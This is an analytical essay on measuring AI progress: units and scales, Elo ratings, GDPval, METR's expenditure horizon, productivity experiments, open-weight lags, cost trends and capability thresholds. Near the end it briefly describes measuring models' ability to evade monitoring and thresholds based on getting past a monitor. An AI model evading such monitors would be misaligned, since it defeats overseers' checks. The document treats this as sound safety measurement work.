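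Old and new models should be tested on the same tasks. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the time horizon doubled 4.7 times on METR's original suite and 5.9 times on the January 2026 suite. A chart that switched suites between the two models would show 5.3 doublings, which matches neither suite. Rerunning older models on the new suite avoids this, provided it has enough easy tasks for them to pass.

It also helps to plot the trend in several reasonable units. On METR's suite, progress sped up in 2024 whether we plot minutes, log minutes or raw scores. Ho and colleagues' data still show a speed-up if we replace capability *C* with *e*<sup>*C*</sup>, with annual growth rising from 42% to 99%. Epoch AI treats a change in the ECI's slope as a sign of faster or slower progress, but some order-preserving rescaling could always remove the bend, so we have to ask whether there is any other reason to use that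 rescaling. When a shape appears in only one set of units, the report should name those units.

The most demanding check is to publish a prediction and wait. For the ECI, three accounts of the autumn of 2026 imply different records a year after Claude Fable 5:

| Account | Expected record on 9 June 2027 |
|---|---|
| The old trend continues and the autumn models were outliers | 176 |
| Capability jumped by 6 points once, then returned to the old pace | 182 |
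| The pace has doubled since June 2026 | 191 |

Epoch AI's prediction range for the start of 2027 runs from 166 to 176, so one new model may not distinguish between the first two accounts, though it should distinguish either of them from the third. Forecasters should also save the current benchmarks and scores, because a later refit could move the record by several points even if the models don't change.

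## Metrics in wins, money and time saved

Measuring AI capability in wins, dollars or hours avoids arguments about the units of the scale, because these units already exist outside the test and their meaning doesn't depend on who designed the benchmark. But measurements in all three also change for reasons unrelated to capability, including the choice of opponents, prices and the tasks people give a model.

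### Odds of winning

The Bradley–Terry model gives every player a strength *s*. The chance that player *i* beats player *j* is

*P* = *s*<sub>*i*</sub>/(*s*<sub>*i*</sub> + *s*<sub>*j*</sub>).

A player with strength 3 beats a player with strength 1 in 75% of games, which is odds of 3 to 1. Doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of beating any given opponent, and a player with strength 0 would always lose. Strength is therefore measured on a ratio scale with a true zero.

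Elo ratings, which come from chess, are a logarithm of this strength. If *R* is the rating, *s* is proportional to 10<sup>*R*/400</sup>, and the formula becomes

*P* = 1/(1 + 10<sup>−(*R*<sub>*i*</sub> − *R*<sub>*j*</sub>)/400</sup>).

A lead of 400 points gives *P* = 1/(1 + 1/10) = 10/11, or odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 points gives odds of 100 to 1. The ECI uses the same S-curve, with a benchmark in place of the opponent.

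Suppose the best model gains 200 Elo points a year:

| Year | Elo | Strength (year 1 = 1) | Chance of beating the year 1 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1,200 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 3 | 1,400 | 10 | 91% |
| 4 | 1,600 | 32 | 97% |
| 5 | 1,800 | 100 | 99% |

The Elo trend is a straight line, strength grows exponentially, and the win rate levels off. We still have to choose among these measures, but strength now has a concrete meaning, since a model with ten times the strength has ten times the odds of beating the same opponent.

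We can also check whether the scale works. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A should beat C at 6 to 1. If C usually beats A instead, as in rock-paper-scissors, no single set of strengths fits the results.

The odds of winning can be a poor guide to the size of a difference in performance. This matters little in a contest, where being good is almost the same as being likely to win, but most work is not a contest. Suppose one sprinter averages 10.0 seconds over 100 metres and another averages 10.2, a difference of 2%. If each runner's times vary with a standard deviation of 0.05 seconds, the faster runner wins 99.8% of races, a gap of about 1,050 Elo points. With the same averages and a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, the faster runner wins only 61%, a gap of about 80 points.

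A model that always writes slightly better reports than its rival could win nearly every comparison, even if the client would be equally happy with either report. A 1,000-point rating lead would then reflect how consistently the model wins much more than the value of its work.

### Chess engines and draws

Even in chess, a rating depends on how the organisers set up the games. The best engines no longer lose to people, so games against people can't measure how far ahead the engines are. Strong engines draw most games against each other from the normal starting position.

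Elo counts a draw as half a win. Suppose one engine wins 5 games out of 100 and draws the other 95. Its score is 52.5%, which gives it a lead of 17 Elo points. To get more decisive results, engine tournaments use opening positions that favour one side. If the same engine wins 30 games, draws 65 and loses 5 from these positions, its score is 62.5% and its lead is 89 points.

A chart of engine ratings could therefore flatten because more games end in draws, and then steepen when organisers choose sharper openings. The sharper openings do reveal a real difference between the engines, but perhaps in a skill they would rarely need in a normal game.

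### Leaderboards based on people's preferences

On a preference leaderboard, a user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site fits Bradley–Terry strengths or Elo ratings to the votes. A win means only that a voter preferred one answer, so the scores depend on who votes and what they ask.

Suppose model A wins 75% of votes against model B on programming requests and 40% on everything else. If half the requests are about programming, A wins 57.5% overall and leads by about 53 Elo points. If only a fifth are, A wins 47% and trails by about 21 points.

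Easy requests can also hide progress. If two models answer 80% of requests equally well, voters choose between them at random on those requests. A model that wins every vote on the remaining 20% still wins only 60% overall, a lead of about 70 Elo points. Elo ratings have no upper limit, but they can level off until people ask harder questions.

Developers can also tune a model to please voters. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick optimised for conversation, and it came second on the best-known leaderboard. The public version later ranked about thirty places lower. These leaderboards are good evidence of which answers their users like, which matters to a company building a chatbot, but weaker evidence about tasks where a voter can't easily spot a mistake, such as a long calculation.

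### Comparisons with professionals

OpenAI's GDPval compares a model with human experts instead of with another model. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, in nine industries that OpenAI chose for their share of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and each task asks for a finished product such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Other experts in the same occupation compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which.

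OpenAI reports these shares of wins and ties for three of its models:

| Model | Release | Wins or ties | Odds of a win or tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 38.8% | 0.6 to 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% | 2.4 to 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% | 4.9 to 1 |

The score rose by about 8 percentage points a month in the first interval and 4 in the second, so the pace of progress seems to have halved. But the odds rose by about 0.4 a month and then by 0.9, so by that measure the pace seems to have doubled.

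The highest win rate a model can reach in practice may be below 100%. If graders choose the worse piece of work 10% of the time, a model that is always better than the professional will score only 90%. Further improvements in the model's work won't raise that score.

The score also depends on how ties are counted. A model with 40% wins, 30% ties and 30% losses scores 70% under OpenAI's rule, which counts ties as wins. It would score 55% if a tie counted as half a win, as in chess, and 40% if only wins counted. The model has passed the professionals under the first two rules but not the third.

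Researchers also disagree about which professions to include. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that GDPval is wrong to choose fields by their share of GDP. They think a test of frontier progress should cover the fields where the best models will matter most, because many tasks already don't justify the price of those models. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate.

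This is a sensible choice for someone deciding where to use an expensive model. But a trend on GDPx would be weak evidence about the average office job, and the benchmark's list of fields depends on a forecast of where AI will be useful. The choice of fields can also affect which model comes first. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest overall score on GDPx despite doing badly at software engineering.

### The expenditure horizon

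In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, a metric in dollars. It is the budget at which an AI agent (a model that works through many steps with tools) and a human make the same improvement to something measurable. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the human achieves more on larger ones.

METR tried the metric on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The rules fix the hardware (eight Nvidia H100 chips) and the log-loss the model must reach, but contestants can change almost everything else. Since May 2024, they have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

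METR first estimated how much it costs people to make progress. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six improvements that together saved 9.8% of the training time. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every contribution. METR settled on about 16 hours of work per 1% improvement, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which it rounded to $2,500.

METR then gave six AI models the March 2026 record and let each spend up to $10,000, including the cost of chips for experiments. It reran the solutions that the models claimed were improvements, because training times vary from run to run and a model that keeps its best result will sometimes keep a lucky one.

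If *g*(*X*) is the percentage improvement an agent makes with *X* dollars, its expenditure horizon is the value of *X* at which

*g*(*X*) = *X*/2,500.

For example, an agent might find a 1.2% improvement for $1,000 and then make no further progress. A person would need $3,000 to do the same, so the agent's horizon is $3,000. If the agent's costs halved, its horizon would stay at $3,000, but its cost saving, an alternative metric that METR also describes, would rise from $2,000 to $2,500.

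GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300, which is little compared with the roughly $250,000 of labour that METR estimates people have put into the speedrun in total. The speedrun's maintainer would accept about 70% of the ideas from the two newest models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

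The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold increase in the assumed cost raises Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. It also changes which model is ahead, although METR regards the ranking as roughly stable. The true cost could well be higher than $2,500, because the estimate leaves out most of the earlier research contributors relied on.

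The trend in this metric can also curve sharply upwards without any sudden change in the agents. Suppose an agent's improvement is *aX*<sup>*b*</sup>, where *b* is below 1 because its returns diminish. Setting this equal to *X*/2,500 gives

*X* = (2,500*a*)<sup>1/(1−*b*)</sup>.

Doubling *a* quadruples the horizon when *b* is 0.5 and multiplies it by 32 when *b* is 0.8. If an agent's returns no longer diminish faster than a person's, the two curves may never cross, in which case there is no horizon. METR suggests using the agent's own cost per 1% improvement instead.

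The horizon depends on capability, but also on wages, whether developers have trained their models on the speedrun, and what improvements earlier agents have already found. The March record included some AI-written changes, which probably left fewer easy improvements for the agents in METR's test. The metric measures agents working alone, so it could miss a large benefit to people who use them as assistants.

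### Revenue and willingness to pay

Revenue is easier to observe, and customers have a reason to think carefully before spending their own money. But revenue is the number of users times requests per user times price per request, and capability is only one influence on each.

Newsroom America reports an OpenAI study in which weekly requests to frontier models per active business user rose 3.5-fold between April and November 2026, doubling about every four months. If the price per request had halved over the same period, revenue per user would have risen only 1.75-fold. If the price had fallen by three-quarters, revenue would have dropped by an eighth.

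The study linked gains on benchmarks to faster growth in usage, which suggests that customers respond to better models. But usage also grows as companies connect AI to their software and employees learn what it can do. Even a model that never improved could have an S-shaped revenue curve as it spread through the economy. Competition can also reduce revenue, since a company may have to cut its prices when a rival releases a similar model.

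Willingness to pay is closer than revenue to what a model is worth to a user. Someone might be willing to pay $1,000 a month for the only model that can do a job, but pay $20 because several companies offer such a model, and revenue includes only the $20. METR (2026) therefore asked technical workers how much money they would hypothetically accept to go without AI tools, as well as how much they spent on them.

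OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median of 101 respondents would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The trade was hypothetical, and the value of access depends on what else the team could use. If a slightly weaker agent were free, the best one would be worth much less to the team, even though it would be just as capable.

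Spending inside an AI company is even harder to interpret. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. The researchers don't pay for this usage themselves, so the fourfold rise reflects how much computing they used rather than how much they valued it.

### Time saved in controlled experiments

The most direct way to measure time saved is to let people use AI on some tasks and not on others. METR did this with 16 experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks in their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had believed AI was making them about 20% faster.

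In August 2025, METR began a larger study with newer tools, which eventually covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these estimates the following February:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of them, in the later study | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

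For the returning developers, the change from +19% to −18% means AI became about 1.45 times as helpful (1.19/0.82). But the intervals overlap, and two points can't show whether the trend is a line or a curve.

METR considers the later results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without it. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made recruitment harder. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they withheld some tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI.

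These gaps can hide most of the effect. Suppose AI saves 20% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 80% on the other half, and all the tasks take equally long without AI. The true saving is 50%, but the study will find 20% if the developer submits only tasks of the first kind. As AI improves, more developers may hold back their most suitable tasks, so the measured trend could stay flat while the real saving grows.

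*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, supports the idea that the effect varies a lot between tasks. It estimated a speedup of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developer who benefited most had an estimated speedup of 25%. Tasks that developers never submitted might have shown larger effects.

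Running several agents at once also made time hard to record. A developer who starts an agent and works on something else for an hour could count that hour toward the first task, the second or both. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments in which developers would be more likely to follow the rules. It could also assign the same tasks to everyone, which would prevent developers from holding any back but would make the work less realistic.

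Even perfect measurements could give trends of different shapes. If the time saved rises from 50% to 75% to 87.5%, the second gain is half the first, but the worker's speed doubles each time, from 2 to 4 to 8 times the original. Time saved can't exceed 100%, while speed has no such limit.

### Speed, output and value

People also change what they work on when AI makes some tasks faster. METR distinguishes between the speedup on old tasks, the speedup on new tasks and the increase in value. Suppose an analyst used to spend eight hours a day writing reports. AI doesn't help with reports but makes building dashboards ten times as fast, so the analyst now spends four hours on each.

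AI has not sped up the analyst's old work of writing reports. Measured on the new day's work, the analyst is 5.5 times as fast, because those 8 hours of work would have taken 44 without AI (4 for reports and 40 for dashboards). If an hour of AI-assisted dashboard work is worth 1.5 times as much to the employer as an hour of report writing, the value of the day has risen by only 25%. The analyst rarely built dashboards before because they weren't worth 40 hours.

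In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR is rightly sceptical of the size of this effect, since the developers in its first experiment badly misjudged their own speed.

Companies can count output instead, such as lines of code, but more code doesn't mean proportionally more progress. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents must have at least doubled researchers' total output, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

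Suppose research output is proportional to the cube root of the amount of code, with other work unchanged. Eight times as much code then gives twice as much research. With a square root, it would give about 2.8 times as much. We can't tell which relationship is right from the line count alone, and the count would be inflated if AI tends to write longer programs.

### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

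OpenAI also measures how often agents finish the work its researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", groups this work by how long it would take a person. The Rundown AI gives the estimated shares that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

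The success rate rose by about 22 percentage points in both rows. The odds of success rose by a factor of 2.9 on the shorter tasks and 3.6 on the longer ones.

We can roughly convert these figures to a time horizon by fitting METR's S-curve through the middle of each band. The 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. This pace is similar to that on METR's own tasks, but the horizon is far shorter than the working week METR estimated for GPT-6 Astra. Neither figure is precise, because the fit uses only two bands and both horizons are close to or below the bottom of the shorter band.

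Success also differs widely by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and the share of monitoring rose from zero to 40%, overall success would rise from 25% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

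That is almost all of the observed increase on the shorter tasks, and the mix of work did change. OpenAI's earlier post *Research acceleration* (2026) found that researchers had notably increased their use of agents for monitoring between January and August. The actual mix includes many other kinds of work, so this doesn't show that the gains are an illusion. Researchers may also have given better agents harder problems within each category, which would hide some of the improvement.

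The success rates in the September analysis are also uncertain because an AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with an unclear outcome. If the unclear cases failed more often than the rest, the reported rates were too high. The amount of human help also matters, because over the six months before OpenAI posted the analysis, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

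Anthropic uses a different definition. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the index weights tasks by human working time. A supervised task can count as led by Claude but not as completed without intervention, so readers can't tell from the two companies' percentages which has automated more of its research.

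OpenAI could separate the effect of better agents from that of a changed mix of tasks by saving a sample of March's tasks, with the code as it stood then, and giving them to October's agents. This would turn everyday work into a fixed benchmark, which would eventually saturate like any other.

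## Questions whose answers do not depend on the scale

Most disputes about the shape of a capability trend are about the size of the gaps between scores. We don't need to know those sizes to tell which of two models is ahead, when a model first reached a given level, how many months one developer trails another, or what it costs to reach a fixed level. These answers stay the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores.

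### Vertical and horizontal gaps

Suppose two developers each release a model every six months, and all the models take the same test. The table gives the gap between them in raw scores, in natural logarithms of the scores, and in logits, where the logit of a score *s* is ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)):

| Date | Leader | Follower | Gap in points | Gap in logarithms | Gap in logits | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
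| January 2025 | 35% | – | – | – | – | – |
| July 2025 | 55% | 35% | 20 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 6 months |
| January 2026 | 75% | 55% | 20 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 6 months |
| July 2026 | 95% | 75% | 20 | 0.24 | 1.85 | 6 months |

The gap in scores between the leader and the follower stays constant on a raw axis, shrinks on a logarithmic axis, and grows on a logit axis. On all three, the follower reaches each score six months after the leader. Rescaling the score axis can stretch or compress the vertical distance between the two curves, but it doesn't change the horizontal distance, which is the lag in time.

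Let *f* be any order-preserving rescaling and *L* any level. A score *x* is at least *L* exactly when *f*(*x*) is at least *f*(*L*), so the same models reach the level before and after rescaling. The release date of the earliest of those models and the cost of the cheapest therefore stay the same. Lags also stay the same, because a lag is the difference between two such dates.

The answer is independent of the scale only if we use dates on which a model actually reached a level. If we interpolate a date between two models, the scale matters again. Suppose the follower scores 85% and the leader went from 75% to 95% in six months. A straight line between the leader's scores crosses 85% after 3.0 months on a raw axis, 3.2 on a logarithmic axis and 2.1 on a logit axis. We avoid the problem by using the release date of the leader's first model to score at least 85%. Claude Fable 5.2's lead of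 about five months over the ECI trend does depend on the scale, because it comes from dividing a gap in points by the slope of a fitted line.

### How far open-weight models trail

Lags in months are especially useful for comparing open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through a service the developer controls. A developer can restrict access to a closed model that turns out to be dangerous but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. If closed models gain a dangerous ability in January and open-weight models are six months behind, anyone may have access to that ability by July.

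On general benchmarks, open-weight models lag the closed frontier by about three months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Raschka seems to have counted up to the day of the calculation, because counting back from 3 December gives 1 September and 9 June, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. A lag counted this way grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears, whereas a lag counted to a model's release date stays fixed.

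In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be about seven months. One likely reason for the mismatch is that records come in jumps. If a closed model raises the record from 150 to 160 in January, it reaches every level in between on the same day. An open-weight model that scores 151 in April is three months behind, although it trails by 9 points.

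Gaps in points can also change when Epoch AI refits the index. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average gap at about 7 points and compared it to the gap between o3 and GPT-5. Those two models are now 2.9 points apart on the ECI, but their release dates are still less than four months apart. A refit can change a lag, though, if it changes which closed model first matched an open-weight one.

The choice of tasks matters more, because changing tasks is not just a rescaling. In cybersecurity, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scores where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own cybersecurity tests for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a further estimate for interpreting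 photos of furniture assembly:

| Tasks | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General (ECI) | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General (ECI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| General (Raschka) | December 2026 | 93 days |

Someone worried about cyberattacks should therefore plan for a delay of around half a year, and someone choosing a model for general office work can use the shorter figure.

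Open models also tend to lag further behind on tests that developers can't see. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of 8–10 months on 8 private benchmarks and 4–6 months on 9 public ones. This fits Epoch AI's warning that developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively to benchmarks, which would make the lag look too short. At the frontier's usual pace, tuning that added 2 points to a model's ECI would hide nearly two months of lag. Ordinary measurement error of 2 points would shift the measured lag by the same amount in either direction, so the change from three months to four on the ECI may be partly noise.

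A single release can also change the measured gap quickly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Artificial Analysis index and puts the widest gap, 9.8 months, at DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. The study of public and private benchmarks puts the narrowest gap around DeepSeek-R1, released a month later. The two studies use different tasks, but the models also differ because R1, unlike V3, was a reasoning model.

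### The cost of a fixed score

We can treat cost the same way by asking for the cheapest model that reaches a given score. The answer is the same whether we write that score as 75% or as odds of 3 to 1. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) does this for five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and finds that the cost of a given score falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

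For example, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about $0.30 per question with a reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question. The price fell 725-fold, or roughly 80-fold a year, which is much faster than average.

Costs fall at different rates on different tasks and at different times. They fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics. The cost of a given level of performance fell at a rate of 75-fold a year when that level was new, but at 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up.

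The estimated fall in price also depends on the performance level we choose. In an earlier analysis of six benchmarks, Epoch AI found yearly falls from 9-fold to 900-fold across levels. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites another study that found 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

An average over several score levels partly depends on the scale, because someone has to decide how to space the levels. Suppose the cost of reaching a given score falls 5-fold a year for scores up to 60% and 50-fold a year for higher scores. If we take a level every 10 points from 10% to 90%, the geometric mean is an 11-fold fall a year. If we take 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%, which are about equally spaced in logits, it is 28-fold, even though the underlying costs are the same.

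Prices can fall without models becoming more efficient, because chips get cheaper or a company cuts its profit margin or sells at a loss. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that the price of a correct test answer can also fall much faster than the cost of finished work. If a task needs $1 of AI and $4 of human checking, a 13-fold fall in the price of AI reduces the total only from $5.00 to $4.08.

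### Training efficiency

Researchers also ask how much less computing power they need each year to train a model to a given level. This question doesn't depend on the scale either, but a common way of answering it does. Ho and colleagues assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*.

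Here *C* is capability, *F* is training compute, *k* is the gain from extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the training methods and data. The estimate of *k* comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family differ in size but share much the same training recipe. The average value of *k* was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. ln *F* can therefore fall by 0.297/0.168 = 1.77 a year while *C* stays fixed, so the required compute falls by a factor of *e*<sup>1.77</sup>, or about six, each year.

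The estimate depends heavily on *k*. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a 4-fold yearly fall, and using only Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold fall. Including statistical error widens the range to between 1-fold (no improvement) and 50-fold. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best training methods instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to 9-fold.

The straight-line assumption also makes the answer depend on the units of capability. Suppose an old training recipe gives a capability of 1.0 with 1 unit of compute and 1.4 with 10 units. A new recipe gives 1.8 with 10 units. If capability rises in a straight line with log compute, the old recipe would need 100 units to reach 1.8, so the new one is 10 times as efficient.

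If we replace each capability *C* with *e*<sup>*C*</sup>, the three values become 2.7, 4.1 and 6.0. A straight line through the first two reaches the third at about 310 units of compute, so the new recipe now seems 31 times as efficient. The models and their ranking haven't changed. The two answers differ because nobody trained an old-recipe model that reached the new level, so we have to extrapolate.

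If such a model existed, we could compare its compute with that of the new one. Ho and colleagues did something close to this, comparing models within narrow bands of capability. Their estimates ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10. This method needs no assumption about how capability rises with compute, but it relies on small numbers of models that happen to be similarly capable. Short intervals also magnify errors. If one model used a fifth of the compute of another released six months earlier, the yearly rate is 25-fold, but if the true ratio was a tenth, the rate is 100-fold.

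The central estimates are fairly close, at 6 and 10, and both suggest rapid improvement. But neither is precise enough to show whether efficiency gains have sped up.

### Capability thresholds

Safety rules often depend on whether a model has reached a certain level of capability, rather than on how fast models are improving. According to a 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, some developers' safety frameworks specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

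Whether any model had reached a threshold by a given date is a yes-or-no question. People who disagree about the shape of the trend can still agree on what to do when the answer becomes yes. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds AI safety research, makes a similar point about commitments that take effect at a threshold. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" still depends on the scale, because it compares rates.

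A threshold has to be specific enough to test. The Frontier Model Forum describes an experiment in which novices try to carry out simulated versions of the main steps of a biological attack, some with an AI model and some without. Suppose the model raises their success rate from 5% to 12% on one task and from 40% to 65% on another. Only the first result would break a rule against doubling the success rate, and only the second would break a rule against raising it by 20 percentage points. Developers need to choose the rule before they see the results.

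Noise is also a problem, particularly when a model is near the threshold. With 50 novices in each group, a rise from 10% to 20% has a standard error of about 7 points, so the experiment couldn't reliably distinguish a real effect from chance. A model that fails an easy test probably lacks the dangerous ability, but one that passes may or may not have it, so the developer then needs a harder test.

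Some people want to use capability thresholds to control the pace of AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when developers build AIs above a specified capability level. Applying this definition requires agreement on how to measure the level, but not a scale with equal intervals.

### Anthropic's proposal

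OpenAI's Pachocki suggested that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The choice of scale doesn't matter for a limit on loss, since a log-loss of 0.8 and a perplexity of 2.23 are the same threshold.

The choice of metric still matters a great deal. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, which oaoage's Japanese summary, *Anthropic の研究* (2026), explains. Loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, and developers can change it by adjusting the training set-up or the format of the evaluation. A limit on loss could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

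Four OpenAI models illustrate the first drawback. The last column gives their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index, so no rescaling can make the two rankings agree. A rule that barred models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, while a limit of 145 on the index would have done the reverse.

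Anthropic therefore proposes to combine several measurements and share data with OpenAI and other companies. According to oaoage, it plans to measure models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. In September, Anthropic had already published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers different measurements: the share of AI research done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power.

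A company could set thresholds on the first two planned measurements, and stop when a model passes a certain score on an index or gets past a monitor in more than a set share of tests. The third measurement, the speed-up, is harder to separate from the scale. If Anthropic measures the speed-up by the slope of a capability index, the result depends on the spacing of the index. If Anthropic instead compares how long researchers take to finish the same projects with and without AI, the result is a ratio of two times, which doesn't depend on any capability scale.

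### The size of an advance

Dates, lags and costs don't measure how large an advance was. Two models separated by a three-month lag might be nearly interchangeable for most users, or only one of them might be able to find serious flaws in software. We also can't infer from past dates whether the next advance will matter more than the last.

We can't measure an advance by how long it took without assuming a rate of progress, which is what we want to find out. Suppose models reach three levels in January, July and October. The second step took half as long as the first, but progress may still have slowed if the third level was only slightly harder than the second. We could make the intervals longer or shorter by choosing different levels.

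We can compare two developers' speeds without a scale when both pass through the same capability levels. If the leader took 12 months to get from one level to another and the follower took 6, the follower moved twice as fast between them, however far apart the levels are. Its lag also shrank by 6 months. AISI found that the lag of open-weight models in cybersecurity fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026, so open-weight models seem to have passed through the recent levels faster than closed models did. We can't use this method to tell whether the frontier is speeding up, because the frontier passes each level only once.
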